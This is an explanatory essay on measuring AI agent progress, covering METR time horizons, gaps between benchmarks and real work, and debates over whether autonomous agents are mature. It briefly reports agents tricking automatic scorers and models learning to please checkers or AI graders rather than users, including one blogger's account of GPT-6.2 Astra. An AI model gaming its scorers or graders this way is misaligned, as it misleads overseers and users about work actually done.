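# AI research milestones and autonomous performance in the real world: how slow measured progress and fast deployment can both be true

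## Milestones, real-world tasks and deployment

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal, using software tools or a physical body. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent. Researchers track agents' progress mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Companies also deploy agents, and some record how the agents perform.

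In 2026 AI agents' benchmark results looked very different from their results on real work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, maintains one of the best-known benchmarks, a suite of 228 software tasks. In March Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, called the suite nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because the best models solved so much of it that it was barely useful for comparing them. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February, would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person twelve hours. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents at the company, which makes ChatGPT, finished on their own only about 35% of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The comparison is loose, since the models come from different companies and OpenAI's figure is an internal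 estimate. Still, the newer agents did worse on shorter tasks, and the main difference is that the tasks at OpenAI were work its staff wanted done, rather than a benchmark.

### Four things that can change separately

A company might want an agent to process its expense claims. An employee photographs a receipt. The agent reads it, checks it against the travel policy, charges it to a budget, and then pays the claim or sends back a question.

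A *research milestone* is a first success, or a new level of performance, on a benchmark or in a demonstration. Suppose a laboratory tests models on 500 old expense claims with known correct outcomes. A new model that gets 95% of them right, when the previous one got 80%, has reached a milestone. That may not help the company's accounts department if the test claims were clean scans in English, while its own claims include a crumpled taxi receipt from Lisbon and a dinner that two departments agreed to split.

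*Real-world task performance* is how often a system finishes work that somebody wanted done, in the setting where the work arose. Here it is the share of this month's claims that the agent settles correctly. That share can rise without any milestone. If the company writes down its unwritten rule about shared dinners, the same model will settle more claims correctly next month.

An agent is *autonomous* when it completes a task without a person checking or correcting the steps. If a model decides on payments, a clerk may review every decision, only those above $200, or none. The finance director can switch from full review to none in an afternoon without any improvement in the model. Published success rates often don't separate autonomous work from work that needed human help, which is evidence of performance but not of autonomy. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* highlighted a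 finding that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI had needed at least one human intervention.

*Deployment* means putting a system to actual use, supervised or not. *Adoption* is how widely that use then spreads. Deciding whether to deploy a system doesn't change its benchmark score, and the decision can depend on more than how capable the system is. A company might deploy a mediocre agent because it has a backlog of claims, while a bank might decide against a better one because its auditors want a named person to answer for every payment.

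Performance also includes *reliability*, which a single percentage doesn't capture. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds over repeated runs and changed conditions, and how bad its failures are. An agent that settles 90% of claims and asks for help with the rest is much more reliable than one that settles 90% and pays the rest into the wrong account.

### How METR measures a time horizon

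Benchmark percentages are poorly suited to tracking long-term progress. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models soon ace a test, researchers write a harder one, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old. METR addresses this by measuring tasks by how long they take skilled humans. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

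To measure how long its tasks take people, METR hires and times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. The shortest tasks involve looking up a fact; longer ones include training a classifier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that METR typically has about four attempts at each task, discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This gives a single slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. The paper also reports that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead.

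The agents then attempt the same tasks. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes six independent runs per task, scored automatically. Human reviewers check suspicious runs in case the agent tricked the scorer instead of doing the task.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for probabilities, to each agent's results:

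log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task, in minutes. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. On the right, β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles, and α sets the height of the curve. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the left side equals zero, so t = 2^(α/β). At 80% success, the odds are four to one and the left side is about 1.39, which gives a shorter task length.

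For example, METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, as *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed on the forum LessWrong. Those two points fix the curve, giving a β of about 0.56. This implies a success chance of roughly 36% on a task of four and a half hours, twice the 50% horizon. The 50% success rate at the horizon is partly an average over very different tasks. METR reports that on tasks of ninety minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

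METR became famous for its chart of these horizons against the models' release dates. Its first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. By November 2026, a press account, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), put the doubling time at four months. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR fits the curves without using the release dates, so the method doesn't force the growth to look exponential.

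They do criticize the scale, because human time is a poor proxy for difficulty in METR's data between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. A model that goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore advanced much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, though it is most often misread as the time a model can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Stringing short tasks together also does not make a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only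 to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

A long horizon also does not mean that AI can do all jobs. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Even within software, METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person with little context, such as a new hire or a freelancer, so an agent that matches this person has not matched someone who knows the job. In the expenses office, a claim that takes a temp ten minutes on the first morning may take the regular clerk two, because the clerk knows which manager approves travel to Lisbon.

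METR's tasks come with complete instructions, involve no colleagues, and are scored at the end. Most jobs include many *messy tasks*, which have unclear goals, missing context, other people involved, or no automatic check of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that people at work often do not know at the start what needs doing, and may disagree at the end about whether it went well.

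People disagree about how much this damages the measure. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, which seems too strong. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025), which introduced the idea, reported that how long a task takes humans strongly predicted whether a model would complete it, so the scale does capture something about difficulty. But the same post acknowledged that the best models of the day could not reliably handle fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that the link between rising capability and real-world impact was unclear. METR has since added more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and models remain weaker on those that call for judgment.

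The highest estimates on the chart are also very noisy. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it had been using, and its twelve-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the suite has few very long tasks, and their human times are more often guesses. If the true value were 5 hours, the contrast with OpenAI's 35% would be much smaller. A value that low looks less likely after May, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the suite's sixteen-hour limit for reliable measurement, but the exact size of the difference is still unreliable.

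### Level gaps and trend gaps

Suppose agents manage shorter tasks at work than on tests. It matters a great deal whether that shortfall stays the same. A *level gap* is a constant factor between performance on tests and on real work. A *trend gap* is a difference in their growth rates, so the factor changes over time. In both of the invented examples below, agents start with a real-work horizon one tenth as long as their test horizon.

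| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon on tests | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
| Horizon on real work, with a level gap | 6 minutes | 24 minutes | 96 minutes | 6.4 hours |
| Horizon on real work, with a trend gap | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 24 minutes | 48 minutes |

With the level gap, real work is still a factor of ten behind the test results after three years, but has grown just as fast. With the trend gap, it is a factor of eighty behind. Somebody who saw only the first column could not tell which gap applied, and most comparisons between a benchmark and a workplace contain only the equivalent of that column.

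*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, argues that even if its absolute measurements are off by a factor of 10, the trend still leads in under a decade to agents that do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. Later checks of the method support treating the trend as more reliable than the absolute levels, at least within the benchmark. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in those times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's human testers may have been stronger on the harder tasks, which could still distort the trend, but he lacked the data to test this.

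None of that rules out slower progress on real work than on the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares OpenAI's internal task records with extrapolations of METR's chart. He claims that, at 80% success, the real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. This is the right kind of evidence because both series are dated, but the real-work data covers four months at one company, and the benchmark side is a projection. Not all of OpenAI's figures suggest slow progress, either. Agents' unaided success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% between March and October.

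### Four combinations

Measured progress can be slow or fast, and so can deployment. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, had both kinds of speed: Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, describe how a novelty of January 2025 had become an unremarkable tool for millions of daily users by the autumn. Household robots have had neither. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts their success at 12% of household tasks and describes the move of AI into physical spaces as still early. (The choice of measure matters here, since robotic manipulation in the simulated benchmark RLBench has reached 89.4%.)

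Second Thoughts gives a historical example of fast measured progress with slow deployment. By 2018, language models were beating people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. If Naam's reading is right, OpenAI is an example of slow measured progress with fast deployment. While the 80% horizon rose slowly, the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose 62% from September to October. Driverless taxis may be another example, since they carry paying passengers while robots in general still struggle outside controlled settings.

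Test scores and use can diverge in two ways, and the explanations differ. If scores climb and use lags, the tests may have missed something that the work requires, as the reading tests did. Or the systems may be able to do the work while buyers hold back, which is how Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* interprets corporate caution after the Mythos result. If use climbs and scores lag, somebody is getting value from a system that often fails. Usually a person is catching the failures, or the buyer has narrowed the job to what the system can do. For example, a company can sensibly run every expense claim through an agent that settles only 60% of them, provided its clerk can spot the other 40% quickly.

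## The argument that the technology is not yet mature

A clerk has to catch the expense agent's mistakes because the agent can't yet do the whole job. Many people expect arrangements like this to last, on the grounds that agents lack abilities the whole job needs and that these will take years to develop. This is the *argument from immaturity*. It has four premises:

1. To act autonomously in a complex environment, a system needs certain capacities, such as planning many steps ahead.
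2. At least one of those capacities is immature.
3. Nobody will deploy such systems until the capacities they need are mature.
4. The immature capacity will take a long time to mature.

If all four premises are true, nobody will deploy such systems soon. One immature capacity is enough for the argument to work, because a car that detects objects very well but cannot plan a left turn still needs a driver. This makes premise 2 fairly easy to defend, but the argument then depends heavily on premise 1, since a missing capacity only matters if the job requires it.

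Three well-known researchers have defended large parts of this argument. Andrej Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later led Tesla's self-driving work. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. Joseph Sifakis, a systems engineer at the Verimag laboratory in France, wrote *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026).

### The capacities that autonomous action needs

An agent rarely sees everything that matters. A driver who sees a ball roll out from behind a parked van slows down, because a child may follow it. Sifakis credits machine learning with removing the obstacle that held this field back for decades, recognising things like pedestrians and handwriting. He considers the framing problem, his term for working out which facts are relevant, still unsolved. An expense agent might read a hotel receipt perfectly and still miss that the employee was on holiday that week,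 because nothing on the receipt prompts it to check the leave calendar.

Sifakis calls planning over many steps the "Achilles' heel" of AI agents. After each action the agent takes, the environment responds in a way the agent doesn't control, and a good plan has to allow for each possible response. If there are five possible actions and five possible responses, every round multiplies the number of futures by 25. Ten rounds give 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion. Game-playing programs cope by sampling the promising branches, which works because the rules of the game are exact. Selling a house has no such rules, since prices move and the other parties have their own plans. A plan must also respect constraints at every step, such as never hitting anything, while making progress towards a destination. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, maximises the average reward,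 so it helps the system reach the destination but doesn't guarantee that it will never break the constraint.

He concludes that today's agents can plan only for environments that stay still. This seems too strong for software. NewsX's *Who is Andrej Karpathy?* relays Karpathy's account of an agent that built a dashboard for his home cameras in early 2026. It logged into a server, tested a model, built a web page, and looked up how to fix the errors it ran into and fixed them, all in about 30 minutes without his help. The agent was clearly revising its plan as it went. But a home server mostly doesn't change on its own, so the example is weak evidence of how agents would handle traffic or negotiation.

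People also learn on the job. A new clerk who is told on Monday which manager approves travel to Lisbon will still know on Friday. Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that agents lack this *continual learning*. In his view, training leaves a model with only a hazy recollection of what it read, while the text in front of it during a task works more like a person's working memory. The model can use that text very well but doesn't retain it for the next task. LeCun similarly criticizes the lack of persistent memory, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

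A system that works alone must notice its own errors and, where possible, undo them. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that even after Karpathy became enthusiastic about coding agents, he complained that they make wrong assumptions and keep building on them without checking. An expense agent with this fault could mistake one currency for another on the first receipt of a trip and then convert forty more the same way. Some errors are also harder to undo than others, since a clerk can correct a spreadsheet in a minute but may never recover a payment sent to the wrong account.

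Finally, physical systems have to handle objects. A robot emptying a dishwasher must grip a wet glass firmly enough to hold it without breaking it, and notice when a plate is stuck. LeCun described the general difficulty in Seoul in October 2026, saying that no robot can yet do a task without training for it, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though any teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice. IT之家 reported his remarks in Chinese in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

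Few jobs need all of these abilities. An expense agent doesn't need hands, and a robot arm that repeats one movement behind a fence needs very little planning. Sifakis would add others for some jobs, including coordinating with other agents and monitoring the system itself for problems such as a low battery or a faulty sensor.

### Redesigning the task

People can often change a job so that a system needs fewer capacities to do it, whereas Premise 1 assumes that the job dictates which capacities are needed. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, point out that driverless trains can be ready for subways without being ready for general railways. A tunnel keeps out cattle, cars and hikers, so the train has much less to recognise. Some driverless cars likewise combine their sensors with detailed maps recorded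 in advance, so they don't have to work out the layout of every junction on arrival. A company that takes expense data straight from its payment cards no longer needs an agent that can read a crumpled receipt.

A defender of the argument can reply that the subway example is irrelevant, because the premise was about complex environments and a subway tunnel is a simple one. This is fair, but it limits the conclusion to settings that nobody can simplify, and plenty of valuable work may fall outside them.

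Redesign also requires upkeep, such as updating maps, and it can't remove every complication. A taxi driver in Lisbon, for example, may still hand over a paper receipt whatever the company's policy says. The objection therefore works well against predictions about a particular job, where the employer controls most of the conditions, but badly against predictions about a car for any road or a general-purpose office worker, because these must cope with conditions that no one has simplified.

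### What "mature" can mean

Engineers have a standard scale for a technology's maturity, called *technology readiness levels*, which NASA devised for planning space technology and the European Commission adapted for its research funding. The scale runs from a basic principle to a system with a record of working in practice. The descriptions in the table are the ones that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied to AI, and the examples are invented.

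| Level | Description | What it might mean for an expense agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Researchers find that models can pick out totals from text |
| 2 | Technology concept formulated | Somebody proposes using this to settle claims |
| 3 | Experimental proof of concept | A script reads the totals on a few receipts |
| 4 | Technology validated in the lab | Receipt reading and policy checks work together on a developer's computer |
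| 5 | Technology validated in a relevant environment | The combined parts cope with realistic made-up claims |
| 6 | Technology demonstrated in a relevant environment | A full prototype processes a copy of last year's claims |
| 7 | System prototype demonstrated in an operational environment | The prototype handles some of this month's claims in the accounts department |
| 8 | System complete and qualified | The finished version passes the auditors' checks |
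| 9 | Actual system proven in an operational environment | The finished version has settled real claims for a year |

A technology's readiness level depends on how general the system has to be, so Martínez-Plumed and colleagues plot readiness against generality. They found that narrow versions of a technology reach the high levels while more general versions remain lower. A steep drop in the curve shows where the hard problem lies. The ratings leave out cost, regulation and public acceptance, so a system at level 9 may still find few buyers. Assessors may also lower a level 9 rating if wide use reveals a flaw that forces a company to withdraw the system.

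The scale sets no limit on how often a mature system may fail. For safety-critical tasks, Sifakis asks for failure rates on the order of 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation, or one failure in 100 million hours (about 11,400 years) of continuous running. He considers this currently impossible with AI components.

It is also very hard to show by testing that a system meets this standard. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, a tester needs enough hours that this chance would be at most 5% if λ were 10⁻⁸. That requires T ≈ 3/λ, or 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 cars running day and night would need more than three years, and a major software update during that time could make the earlier hours poor evidence about the new version.

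With traditional safety-critical software, engineers can avoid much of this testing by proving from the design that certain failures cannot occur. Sifakis argues that nobody can do this for neural networks, and that tests can reveal defects in them but never prove that there are none. He adds that engineers cannot test only the hardest cases and assume the easy ones will be fine, citing simulations in which driving software handled a difficult traffic situation and then failed in a simpler version of it. For him, maturity includes being able to show that a system is safe, and a good record alone would not be enough.

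These different meanings are a problem for the argument, because "mature" has to mean the same thing in every premise. If it means failing at most once in 100 million hours, premise 2 is very plausible, but premise 3 is false for most office work, since no company demands anything close to that from its expense system. If it means level 9, premise 3 can't be right, because nobody can prove a system in operation before putting it into operation. If it means passing a workplace trial, at level 7 or 8, premise 3 is plausible, because a cautious buyer may well wait for that, but premise 2 has to be checked job by job.

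The argument is therefore strongest for work where regulators or customers insist on a very low failure rate, such as controlling a power grid. Driving is less clear, because a regulator might demand a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ or only require that the cars crash less often than human drivers do.

### Not now, not by a given date, or not by these methods

People use the argument to support three conclusions. The most modest is that complex autonomous systems are not in use now. This conclusion needs only the first three premises, and people can also check it by looking at which systems are in use.

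A stronger conclusion is that such systems will not be in use by a given date, such as 2035. It requires premise 4 and an estimate of how long the missing capacity will take to develop.

The boldest version of this argument is that present methods will never produce systems that can work autonomously in the real world, however much data and computing power companies add. A list of failures can't establish this without a reason why further improvement would stop short of that.

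Someone who reaches that last conclusion, that language models are a dead end, doesn't necessarily expect slow progress. If somebody invents a different method in 2028 that can do the job, the systems may arrive soon afterwards. Someone else might expect language models to succeed eventually, but only after thirty years.

### Karpathy's decade

In October 2025 Karpathy objected to talk of "the year of agents" and told Patel that it would be the decade of agents. He held agents to a demanding standard, that of an employee or intern you would hire. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, noticed that this differed from his own definition, under which he had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before. The two could agree about what agents did in 2025 and still disagree about whether it was the year of agents.

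Karpathy said the agents of the time didn't work as interns because they weren't intelligent enough, handled images and other media poorly, couldn't use a computer properly and couldn't learn continually. He thought these problems could be solved. When Patel asked why that would take ten years rather than one or fifty, Karpathy cited his intuition from about fifteen years of watching predictions in the field: "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me."

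That experience included his work at OpenAI on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, years before language models were good enough to support one. The agent pressed keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward to learn from. Researchers have since returned to the idea, this time building on language models. His history supports the view that agents need other capacities first, but it also shows how quickly a hopeless project can become reasonable once those capacities exist.

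Within three months Karpathy had changed his mind about coding. The Decoder reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. In a post quoted by NewsX, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He still thought they needed human direction, judgement and oversight, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. In May 2026 he joined the team that trains Anthropic's models, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Hires OpenAI Co-Founder Andrej Karpathy in Major Talent Win* (2026), so he now has a professional stake in the question.

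He doesn't appear to have repeated or withdrawn the ten-year estimate since. The two statements are compatible, because an agent can write good code under supervision and still, unlike an intern, forget last week's instructions. But people who cite the estimate as his current view are relying on an interview he gave before the agents he used every day improved a great deal.

### LeCun on language models

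LeCun has been much more consistent. He argues that language models work by predicting the next word, which suits code and mathematics because their sequences are fairly predictable, but that most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. He wants to build *world models*, which learn to predict the consequences of actions so that a system can choose between them. He founded AMI Labs to do this, and Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that it has raised $1.03 billion. He therefore has a financial interest in the claim that his competitors are taking the wrong approach, though he was already making this argument while he worked at Meta.

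Yann LeCun still holds that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, though his wording varies. He told Wired, in remarks quoted by The News International, that they are useful for code but "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". In June 2026 he called building better ones "kind of a slow way", which is milder, since a slow route still gets there. By July he was again describing them as a dead end, according to Dina's summary in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). In late November, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported him as saying that training on written data alone can never produce human-level intelligence.

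LeCun's argument supports the case for immaturity less directly than it may seem. He is talking about human-level intelligence, which an agent could lack and still settle expense claims, or perhaps run an accounts department. The November version also concerns only text, but developers can train the same kind of neural network on audio and video, as Karpathy pointed out to Patel. The argument therefore depends on LeCun's claim that the physical world is too unpredictable for this approach even with the right data. That claim is a serious argument about robots but a weak one about software agents, because they work largely with text and code, where he grants that language models do well.

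He is not especially pessimistic about dates either. He told a conference in June that human-level systems would not arrive the following year, which is a very short period for a sceptic to rule out.

### Sifakis on autonomous systems

In a paper published in September 2026, Sifakis argues that agents provide only low-reliability services, mostly in digital settings, such as booking a restaurant table or summarising a document. This description of software agents was out of date by that autumn, when OpenAI's agents were already finishing research tasks unaided. His case about cars, power grids and factories is much stronger, because it rests on failure rates and on the difficulty of verifying neural networks.

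He also rejects the idea that larger models will learn to reason well enough, calling it a technically unfounded gamble. He cites only a personal communication for that phrase, though the rest of the paper gives reasons. He proposes combining machine learning with symbolic AI, meaning explicit rules and logic, and with conventional systems engineering. He doesn't think LeCun's world models would be enough, because predicting what will happen doesn't settle what the system should do about it. The two critics agree that scaling up language models will not suffice but disagree about what is missing, which makes it hard to estimate how long the missing part will take to develop.

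Sifakis gives no date, and he allows that systems of many agents could still succeed. He says that nobody should deploy a system where trust is essential unless they can verify that it is trustworthy. Premise 3 is a prediction, so someone can fully accept this recommendation and still expect companies to ignore it.

### What evidence bears on which premise

Systems that were redesigned to avoid needing a capacity are relevant to premise 1. A driverless subway, for example, shows that a railway could run without a certain capacity, but it doesn't show that anyone has developed that capacity.

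Test scores and work logs are evidence about premise 2, but only for the jobs and failure rates they cover. A time horizon at 50% success is almost no evidence about whether a system fails once in a thousand hours or once in 100 million hours.

The behavior of buyers, insurers and regulators bears on premise 3. Sifakis cites the research firm Forrester's assessment that about three-quarters of enterprises are adopting AI agents, but only a tiny minority run them in production. Another firm, Gartner, predicts that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Sifakis thinks these figures confirm that the technology falls short. But Gartner's reasons include rising costs and unclear business value as well as poor risk controls, and a company that cancels a project because it costs too much isn't waiting for the technology to mature. Heavy use of an agent counts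 against premise 3 but doesn't show that the agent is mature, since a clerk may be correcting its work.

The evidence for premise 4 is how long earlier capacities took to develop and how well people predicted it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress and found most of them too slow, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a capacity is decades away. It is weaker evidence that any particular capacity will come soon, because eighteen months is a short record and fast progress in one capacity, such as writing code, may not carry over to another, such as handling a wet glass.

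## Why gains on tests may not carry over to open-ended work

Tests leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult, so an agent could do very well on them and still lack something that a job requires. This matters for premise 2 of the argument from immaturity, which says that some capacity an agent needs is still immature. The premise looks hard to defend for computer work, because the best agents complete software tests that would take a skilled person more than a working day, but it could still be true if the missing capacity is one the tests don't measure.

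### How a test differs from a workplace

Robotics engineers have faced this problem for decades. They often train a robot in a computer simulation, where a fall costs nothing, and then find that it does worse in a real building. They call this loss the *sim-to-real gap*. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply the idea to software agents and define the gap as:

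G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

Here π is the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions. ψₛ is its score in the simulation, and ψᵣ is its score on the same measure in the real setting. If an expense agent settles 95% of test claims but only 70% of this month's real claims, its gap is 25 percentage points. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in what the agent observes, what it can do, how the environment responds, and what counts as success.

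Liu and colleagues' only measured example concerns observation. Agents at work receive typing errors, bad scans, irrelevant messages and requests in many languages. In a study they cite, models given instructions in Chinese often chose the right software tool but filled in its fields in Chinese, which the software didn't accept. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese. For Qwen3-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. A company choosing between the two by their English results would pick Qwen3-Next, the worse agent for its Chinese-speaking staff.

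This failure isn't strong evidence of an underdeveloped ability, though. Poor understanding of Chinese is unlikely to be the main cause, because all five models in the comparison made fewer errors in Igbo, a Nigerian language with far less written material online. A programmer could probably fix much of the problem by translating each value before the software receives it.

The available actions also differ between tests and real work. A test might give an agent three clearly labelled tools, while a company might have two booking systems with nearly the same name, one of them unused since 2023. Real systems also respond less predictably than test environments. If a payment service times out while the agent is paying an employee, the agent has to find out whether the payment went through before trying again, or the employee may get the money twice.

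Tests usually count correct answers, whereas an employer also cares how long the work took and what it cost. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which changes to what counts as success, such as hidden fees for using a tool, reduced performance the most. But their paper is mainly a research agenda and doesn't estimate the size of the whole gap between tests and open-ended work.

METR has acknowledged similar differences in its own benchmark. Besides the automatic scoring and the absence of colleagues, Witkin quotes three others from its 2025 paper: few tasks require the careful use of a limited resource, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. METR scored its tasks on 16 signs of messiness drawn from these differences. No model in the paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks. Witkin thinks this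 should have been METR's headline result.

He has a point about the level of performance, especially since even METR's messier tasks were tidy enough for a program to score. But the models in that paper date from early 2025 or before, and a success rate at one date doesn't measure how fast performance on messy tasks is improving.

Witkin also notes that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's original suite, have public solutions. Those solutions may have been in a model's training data. This is a separate reason to expect worse results at work, where tasks such as processing a month's expense claims have no published solutions.

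### Missing context

In May 2025, when METR estimated that the best models could handle tasks that take people about an hour, Ho (2025) asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why people were still writing their own emails. Most emails take far less than an hour, and a language model can write one faster than anybody.

Ho went through emails he had received, including one about a possible job and another that followed up on a conversation about a project. To answer them, an agent would have needed to know what he had said in person and what kinds of work he wanted. Some of the context is easy to provide, such as access to his calendar. The rest would require recording his conversations, which raises privacy and security problems.

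A more capable model would still lack the information from those conversations. Missing context can therefore make an agent fail at work even if the underlying model is mature, and the remedy may be better records rather than a better model. But poor records aren't always the only problem, because a new employee also arrives without context and picks it up by asking colleagues. An agent that can't do that, or that forgets the answer by the next task, lacks the continual learning that Karpathy described.

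Ho's other explanation is that time horizons depend heavily on which tasks researchers measure. He credits fellow AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu with the example of chess. If researchers had used chess to measure time horizons in the early 1990s, they would have concluded that computers could do tasks lasting hours or days. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, people succeeded about 73% of the time and took a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI system in May 2025 succeeded a little over 40% of the time. The same generation of models did about half of METR's hour-long software tasks but less than half of OSWorld's roughly two-minute tasks.

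Two participants in a discussion under a copy of Ho's essay disagreed on the point that matters most for forecasts. One expected scores to improve more slowly on benchmarks that are closer to economic output, which would be a trend gap. The other, who appears to be Thomas Kwa of METR, predicted that such tasks would be harder by a constant factor but that performance on them would improve at similar rates, which would be a level gap. He also said that rates of improvement vary significantly between domains.

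### Why training favours tasks that a program can check

Developers use a form of reinforcement learning to train models on coding and mathematics. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each answer, for example by running the code or comparing a number with the known solution. Training then makes the choices that led to correct answers more likely.

Training a model on tasks with checkable answers works because checking is fast, inexpensive and consistent. If developers wanted to train a model to choose research directions in the same way, they might have to wait a year to find out whether one choice was good, and even then researchers could disagree. A model that needs thousands of attempts to learn would learn very little this way.

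In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR gave a similar caution about its study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said that the index behind its estimate covers easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

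Benchmark designers like automatic checking for the same reasons developers do, so the tasks that are easiest to measure are also the ones on which training works best. Benchmark scores would therefore rise faster than general ability even if nobody trained on the benchmarks.

Automatic rewards can also teach a model to satisfy the checker instead of the user. If a program rewards an expense agent only for matching the correct total, that reward doesn't teach the agent to explain a rejected claim clearly. Developers can reward explanations by having another AI model grade them, but then the agent may learn to produce whatever that model scores highly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it seems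 very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one writer's judgment, based partly on other users' reactions, though OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with".

Practice on checkable tasks may still help elsewhere. Somebody who learns to find the cause of a software bug, for example, may get better at investigating why an invoice is wrong. Researchers have tried to measure how much of this transfer happens in models by asking people to judge agents' work.

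### Code that passes its tests

In August 2025, METR published a comparison of automatic scoring with human judgment of the same code. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them. Reviewers read the passing solutions and found none that the projects could have used without changes. Much of the code did its main job correctly but had inadequate tests of its own, poor documentation or untidy formatting.

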